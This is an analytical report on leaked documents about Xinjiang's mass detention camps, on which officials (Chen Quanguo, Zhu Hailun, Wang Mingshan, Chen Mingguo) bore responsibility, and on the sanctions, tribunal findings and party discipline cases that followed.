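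The leaks came out by different routes but support one another, which is the best answer to the denial. The hacked police files include a complete copy of a classified central document that had already appeared in the Xinjiang Papers with parts blacked out. ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation* reports that former detainees confirmed the telegram's description of the camps. One weakness is that Zenz, a declared opponent of the policy, helped assess all three collections, though others also assessed each one. Neither the embassy's statement nor the two officials' replies identified any specific passage as forged.

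### Wang Mingshan and Chen Mingguo

The leaks reveal much less about the two police chiefs. Zenz's article on the Police Files discusses neither of them, and Zhu is the only official named in Bulletins No. 2, 14 and 20. Either chief may still be named in the tens of thousands of hacked files.

Most of the orders date from Wang Mingshan's time as director of the Bureau, which began in February 2017. Judging by his post, he would normally have had to know about them. In the documents, the orders to the police come from the party. Zhu wrote directly to the prefectures' police heads, and Chen Quanguo criticised a prefecture's police force in front of other officials. Neither case shows whether Wang passed on such orders, added to them or objected.

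In January 2021 the news site The Intercept reported on another leak, a police database with about 250 million entries from the Urumqi police and the Bureau, which someone had obtained in 2019. Its records of checkpoints, phone calls and police meetings show how officers watched people while Wang was director, but Zenz classes it as local data rather than a record of leaders' decisions.

The documents in the three main collections end in 2018, two years before Chen Mingguo took over the Bureau, so they cannot show what he did there or later at the Commission.

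### Chen's policy or Xi's?

The Jamestown Foundation's *Evidence of the Chinese Central Government's Knowledge* describes how, before the leaks, most Western experts and journalists came to hold Chen Quanguo responsible for the camps, partly because they had no direct evidence linking the camps to Xi. Chen had also brought his policing methods from Tibet, and the mass detentions began within a year of his arrival.

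Some of the leaked documents strengthen the case against Chen Quanguo. The order to round people up came from the regional leadership, and Chen's language went further than Xi's. In 2014 Xi was worried that attackers with large knives had killed or wounded village police, most of whom were unarmed. Three years later Chen wanted police to use hoods and shackles and be ready to shoot, even though the people they were holding were unarmed and had often done nothing violent. Zenz searched the websites of other provinces for the same combination of hood, handcuffs and shackles and did not find it. Chen was also eager for the job. According to one transcript, he had offered Xi ten years of service in Xinjiang.

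But the documents also make it very hard to argue that Chen Quanguo acted alone. Zenz concludes from the Xinjiang Papers that the central leadership had ordered, or at least clearly encouraged, nearly every major policy in the region since 2016. David Tobin, in *The "Xinjiang Papers"*, also uses them to study how Xi commands policy. In June 2018, Chen told officials that Xi had sent him to stabilize Xinjiang. This is weaker evidence because Chen had an obvious reason to invoke Xi's authority in front of subordinates.

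Zhao Kezhi's speech of 15 June 2018 is stronger evidence, because he spoke as a minister from Beijing. Zenz argues in *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* that the speech shows Xi knew about the re-education campaign and actively supported it, including more money for detention sites and staff. If the transcript is genuine, the central leadership knew what Chen was doing by mid-2018 at the latest. The leadership left him in charge for another three and a half years.

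The leaks support Jessica Batke's view, in ChinaFile, that Chen was the logical endpoint of party policy. They also suggest that it is too simple to call him either the policy's creator or its instrument. Zenz's later paper *Innovating Repression* argues that Xi and the central government directed the campaign, but that pressure to round up everyone led local authorities to detain far more Uyghurs than planned. From 2014, senior officials had told local ones to "innovate" in removing religious extremism, and the camps grew out of those experiments. Zenz compares the result to China's zero-Covid policy, which local officials also enforced to excess.

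The documents suggest that Xi set the aim and tone in 2014, and that the central leadership backed the camps once they existed. Chen, with Zhu below him, appears to have pressed local leaders to fill them. The case of Wang Yongzhi shows why few resisted.

Zenz used to regard the talk of terrorism as a cover for other aims, such as assimilating the Uyghurs. After reading Chen's speeches, he came to think that the leaders believed in the threat but had exaggerated it to the point of paranoia. This gives some support to the government's claim that Chen meant to counter terrorism, but it is not evidence that the threat was any larger or that people had to be detained for wearing a beard.

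The largest remaining gap in the documents concerns the decision to move from re-educating limited groups to detaining people on a mass scale. That decision was probably made between Chen's appointment in August 2016 and the spring of 2017. Xi's speeches came before this period and Zhao's came after it, so they do not settle who made the decision. It is also unclear whether Xi knew of Chen's orders to shoot people who tried to escape.

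## Sanctions, international findings and Party discipline cases

The United States penalised the Xinjiang police before it penalised the men who led them. In October 2019, a month before the China Cables appeared, the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List. They were the Bureau, 19 bodies under it and eight technology companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition company SenseTime. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell them American technology. The listing did not freeze anyone's money, stop anyone from travelling or involve a finding about any individual.

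### The American sanctions of July 2020

On 9 July 2020 the United States sanctioned the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and four officials: Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun. Under Executive Order 13818, which implements the Global Magnitsky Act, the Treasury froze any assets they had in the United States and forbade Americans to do business with them. The freeze extends to any company in which they own half or more.

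The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not apply the same legal test under the order to everyone. Its *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials* (2020) gives the test and the reasons in each case.

Zhu Hailun was the only one of these officials the US Treasury sanctioned for his own conduct. It applied a test that covers anyone responsible for, complicit in, or directly or indirectly engaged in serious human rights abuse. The Treasury said he had set the policies and procedures for the camps, including rules against "escapes" and "abnormal deaths". Both rules appear in his November 2017 telegram, which is part of the China Cables, so the Treasury probably relied on those documents rather than independently confirming them.

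The Treasury listed Chen Quanguo as the leader of a body whose members had committed serious abuses during his tenure. That test does not require proof that he ordered the abuses. The Treasury also said, however, that he began a programme of surveillance, detention and indoctrination after he arrived and carried it out through the Bureau. It did not explain why it chose the easier test.

The Treasury listed Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun as leaders of the Bureau, which it sanctioned the same day. It said the reason was that the Bureau had deployed the IJOP under their command. This part of the announcement is careless. It says Huo led the Bureau from at least March 2017 to 2018 and Wang from at least May 2018, but Wang had been director since February 2017 and the two men served at the same time. It also says, citing press reports, that the IJOP looks exclusively for Uyghurs based on their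 appearance. The wording closely follows an April 2019 New York Times article about facial recognition software that police were using in other parts of China. Human Rights Watch, which had examined the IJOP app, described the IJOP as collecting data on residents generally.

The State Department also barred Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan and their immediate families from entering the United States under Section 7031(c), which requires credible information that an official was involved, directly or indirectly, in a gross violation of human rights. It left out Huo without giving a reason. His omission does not clear him, since he may have been among the unnamed officials on whom the department placed visa restrictions the same day under a separate policy.

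### The joint action of March 2021

On 22 March 2021 the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States imposed coordinated sanctions. The EU, Britain and Canada each sanctioned Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan, Chen Mingguo, Wang Junzheng and the police bureau of the Corps. Wang Junzheng had headed the Commission after Zhu Hailun and before Wang Mingshan, and by then was party secretary of the Corps. The United States, which had already sanctioned Zhu Hailun and Wang Mingshan, added Chen Mingguo and Wang Junzheng.

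| | United States | EU, UK and Canada, March 2021 | Main reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Quanguo | July 2020 | Not listed (Canada added him in December 2024) | Led a government whose members committed serious abuses (US) |
| Zhu Hailun | July 2020 | Listed | Set the rules for the camps (US); oversaw the detention programme as head of the Commission (EU) |
| Wang Mingshan | July 2020 | Listed | Led the Bureau (US); led the Bureau and then the Commission (EU) |
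| Huo Liujun | July 2020 | Not listed | Led the Bureau (US) |
| Wang Junzheng | March 2021 | Listed | Led the Corps, and earlier the Commission (EU) |
| Chen Mingguo | March 2021 | Listed | Directed the Bureau (EU) |
| The Bureau | July 2020 | Not listed | Carried out mass detention and surveillance (US) |
| The Corps's police | Not listed separately; the whole Corps was, in July 2020 | Listed | Managed detention centres and was responsible for forced labour (EU) |

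The EU sanctioned Wang Mingshan and Chen Mingguo, a former and a serving director of the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, but not the Bureau itself. Some press reports said that the Bureau had been sanctioned, but the EU had listed the Corps's separate police force, which neither man commanded.

The EU's reasons are longer than the American ones but rest even more on the posts the men held. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2020/1999* (2021) calls Zhu Hailun responsible for large-scale arbitrary detention because he oversaw and implemented the programme as secretary of the Commission. It adds that he "has been described as the 'architect'" of the programme, without saying by whom, and that he kept a "decisive influence" in Xinjiang after he moved to the regional legislature in 2019. It offers no evidence of this continued influence, and the party also sent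 Wang Mingshan to the legislature when he left the Commission.

Wang Mingshan's entry describes him as "directly responsible" for implementing the programme as director of the Bureau, and cites the Bureau's use of the IJOP to flag people for the camps. The EU used almost the same words about the IJOP for Chen Mingguo, who had been director for about two months, and concluded that he was "therefore responsible" for arbitrary detention and degrading treatment. His listing has the weakest support of them all, because the Bureau had been running the IJOP for years before he took over and the entry mentions no order or decision of his.

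Of the four entries, only Wang Junzheng's mentions forced labour. The EU held him responsible for the Corps's systematic use of Uyghurs and other Muslims as forced workers, particularly in cotton fields.

### Why Chen Quanguo was missing

The European Union, Britain and Canada left Chen Quanguo, the most powerful man in Xinjiang, off their sanctions lists, and none of them gave a public reason. Weak evidence is unlikely to be the reason, because they sanctioned Chen Mingguo when he had been in office for two months, and The New York Times had already published Chen Quanguo's own order for mass round-ups.

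Chen Quanguo's rank is a more likely explanation. He sat on the Politburo, and sanctioning one of its members would have been a much larger diplomatic step than sanctioning provincial officials. EU sanctions also need the agreement of every member state, so a single government could have kept him off the list.

Canada sanctioned Chen Quanguo on 10 December 2024, as one of eight current and former officials it accused of grave rights violations in Xinjiang, in Tibet or against followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. He had been retired for two years by then, which fits the explanation that his rank had shielded him from earlier sanctions but does not prove it. Neither the EU nor Britain is known to have sanctioned him since.

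In December 2021 the United States also sanctioned Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, the former and then-serving chairmen of the regional government. Both are Uyghur.

### What is still in force

The EU's listings expire unless its governments renew them each year. On 1 December 2026, the governments renewed every listing until 8 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Human Rights* (2026). They also extended the legal framework, which expires separately, to December 2031. The Brussels Times' *EU extends its global human rights sanctions until 2031* (2026) reports that the framework now covers 152 people and 49 organisations worldwide.

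The American sanctions depend on a national emergency that the president has to renew every year. A notice in the Federal Register extended it beyond 20 December 2025, so it needs another renewal by 20 December 2026. Renewal is usually a formality, but in July 2026 the Trump administration let the emergency behind its Hong Kong sanctions lapse. *Is the end of US sanctions on some Hong Kong officials* (Lin, 2026) reported that nine of the 48 officials on that list were freed from sanctions and the other 39 were moved to another list with much the same restrictions. Observers read this as a friendly gesture to Beijing after the two presidents met in May. The change did not affect the Xinjiang officials, because the Hong Kong sanctions came under a separate order.

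British and Canadian listings have no yearly expiry and last until the government revokes them.

### Beijing's response

China answered each round with its own sanctions. In July 2020 it sanctioned a US congressional commission on China and four American politicians and officials, including Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz. It responded to the EU on the day of the joint action by sanctioning ten people and four organisations. The list in China Daily (2021) includes five members of the European Parliament, three national legislators and the scholars Adrian Zenz and Björn Jerdén. China banned them and their families from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. Zenz had done much of the research behind the case against the Xinjiang officials.

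China's list was also broader, covering legislators, researchers and a think tank, whereas the EU had sanctioned officials and a police force. *CEEasia briefing sanctions Monday*, from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, noted that the terms were vague. People unsure whether the sanctions applied to them might censor themselves, which would suit Beijing. Within days China had also sanctioned British and Canadian critics, including members of both countries' parliaments.

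The dispute blocked an investment agreement that the EU and China had concluded in December 2020. The European Parliament refused to consider it while its members were under Chinese sanctions. When the EU first renewed its listings in 2021, China's envoy said the agreement could not be ratified until the EU lifted them, according to The Business Standard's *EU extends human rights sanctions, including on Chinese officials*.

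Beijing has since withdrawn part of its retaliation. In April 2025 it lifted the sanctions on members of the European Parliament and on its human rights subcommittee. In January 2026, during a visit by Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, it lifted those on serving British legislators. The EU kept its own listings throughout.

### Whether the sanctions matter

The sanctions were arguably symbolic. A provincial police chief in China has little reason to keep money in New York or Brussels. Wang Mingshan said he felt "honoured" to be sanctioned, and two months later the party promoted him to secretary of the Commission. Wang Junzheng became party secretary of Tibet seven months after he was sanctioned, and Chen Mingguo was promoted to the Commission in 2024. The sanctions did not harm these men's careers in China, and may have helped by marking them as loyal.

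A senior American official told reporters in July 2020 that the listing affected more than a person's reputation, because it limited where they could travel and do business. In the best-known example, Carrie Lam, who led Hong Kong when the United States sanctioned her in August 2020, said she was paid in cash and kept piles of it at home because she had no bank account. Hong Kong's banks depend on access to dollars, so she was much more exposed than an official in Urumqi who uses a state bank and never leaves China.

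In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported an internal Party order that blocked the promotion of senior officials whose spouses or children held significant assets abroad, partly to protect officials from sanctions like those on Russia. The order suggests that asset freezes worry the leadership, but it also makes such freezes less effective.

There is little sign that the sanctions changed policing in Xinjiang. C4ADS found that police bureaus there kept buying surveillance equipment after 2021. Some controls were relaxed under Ma Xingrui, but it is hard to credit the sanctions with this because the camps had already begun to close before the first officials were sanctioned. The sanctions did officially record the officials' names and alleged responsibility, which no court has done.

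### The Uyghur Tribunal and the United Nations

No international court has examined the detentions in Xinjiang. In December 2020 the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court declined to investigate them because they took place in China, which is not a member of the court.

The Uyghur Tribunal was meant to fill this gap. Geoffrey Nice, a British lawyer who led the prosecution of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, set it up in London at the request of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation. It had no legal powers. It heard witnesses and experts in public and gave its judgment on 9 December 2021, using the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

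The Tribunal found that China had committed torture and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. It also found that China had committed genocide, but only by imposing measures intended to prevent births among Uyghurs. It had no evidence of mass killings. It found that Xi Jinping, Chen Quanguo and other very senior officials, whom it did not name in that finding, bore primary responsibility.

This is the most direct finding by any such body against Chen Quanguo. Its main weakness is that China refused to take part, so nobody argued the other side. China had sanctioned both Nice and the Tribunal months before the hearings began. The Tribunal also relied partly on the leaked Xinjiang Papers, so its finding is not wholly independent of them as evidence of what Chen ordered.

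The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, minutes before the term of the high commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, ended. The assessment drew on Chinese laws, official statistics, leaked documents and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in detention facilities. It concluded that serious human rights violations had taken place, and that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute" crimes against humanity. It did not use the word genocide or assign responsibility to any named official.

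In a long reply published with the assessment, the Chinese government called it the product of lies by anti-China forces and defended the camps as a lawful response to terrorism. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the assessment.

### The party's own cases

The Communist Party has investigated several officials who held power in Xinjiang. The three most relevant were not among those sanctioned in 2020 and 2021, and none of the published accusations against them concerns the treatment of detainees.

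**Liu Chen** was a deputy secretary of the Commission when the regional discipline authorities announced an investigation into him in October 2025. They accused him of "serious violations of discipline and law", the party's standard formula, which usually points to corruption. He had held the post only since March and had earlier led Hotan, in the Uyghur south. Caixin's *Senior Xinjiang Judicial Official Snared in Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that Liu was the third party chief of Hotan in a row to come under investigation. One of the others, Yang Fasen, was charged in June 2025 with taking massive bribes.

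**Ma Xingrui**, who succeeded Chen Quanguo as party secretary, is the most senior of the three. The party announced an investigation into him in April 2026 and expelled him on 14 July. Zheng (2026), in *Former Politburo member Ma Xingrui dismissed after corruption investigation*, reported that the party accused him of accepting gifts and money, helping relatives buy houses cheaply, and trading power and money for sex. The party also accused him of breaking its political discipline and losing his beliefs, without tying this to any policy in Xinjiang.

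Prosecutors indicted Ma for bribery in November. They said he had taken "particularly large amounts" in bribes as a government official and as head of the state company that builds China's spacecraft, according to *China indicts ex-Politburo member Ma Xingrui for bribery* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He held the company job years before he went to Xinjiang.

**Zhu Changjie** has the closest connection with the police, as he was director of the Bureau until February 2017, while the system of mass detention was taking shape. 新京报 reports that he had also been party secretary of Aksu prefecture and a deputy secretary of the Commission. On 20 June 2026 the party's central discipline commission announced that he was under investigation for suspected severe violations of party discipline and the law. Xinhua's *Former senior official of Xinjiang under probe* (2026) gave no details,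 so it is unclear what he is suspected of doing or in which post.

Established news outlets have treated these as corruption cases. Reuters described Ma's indictment as part of Xi Jinping's wider campaign against graft, and Zheng stressed how unusual it was for three Politburo members to come under investigation in one term. Xinjiang's leaders also treated Ma's case as one of corruption. At a meeting on his expulsion chaired by Chen Xiaojiang, attendees promised to remove Ma's "bad influence" and spoke about corruption, nepotism and loyalty to the party, according to the regional party newspaper. Its report did not mention policing or the camps.

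The party's public charges do not always reveal its motives, however. State media attributed the fall of Wang Yongzhi, the Yarkand party secretary, to corruption, and only the leaked Xinjiang Papers revealed that he had also released detainees. The newer cases may also have a hidden political motive, but there is no evidence of one. Wang Yongzhi's case also suggests that such a motive need not be concern for detainees, since the party considered it an offence to release them.

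The announcements about Liu Chen, Ma Xingrui and Zhu Changjie do not accuse Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan or Chen Mingguo of anything.
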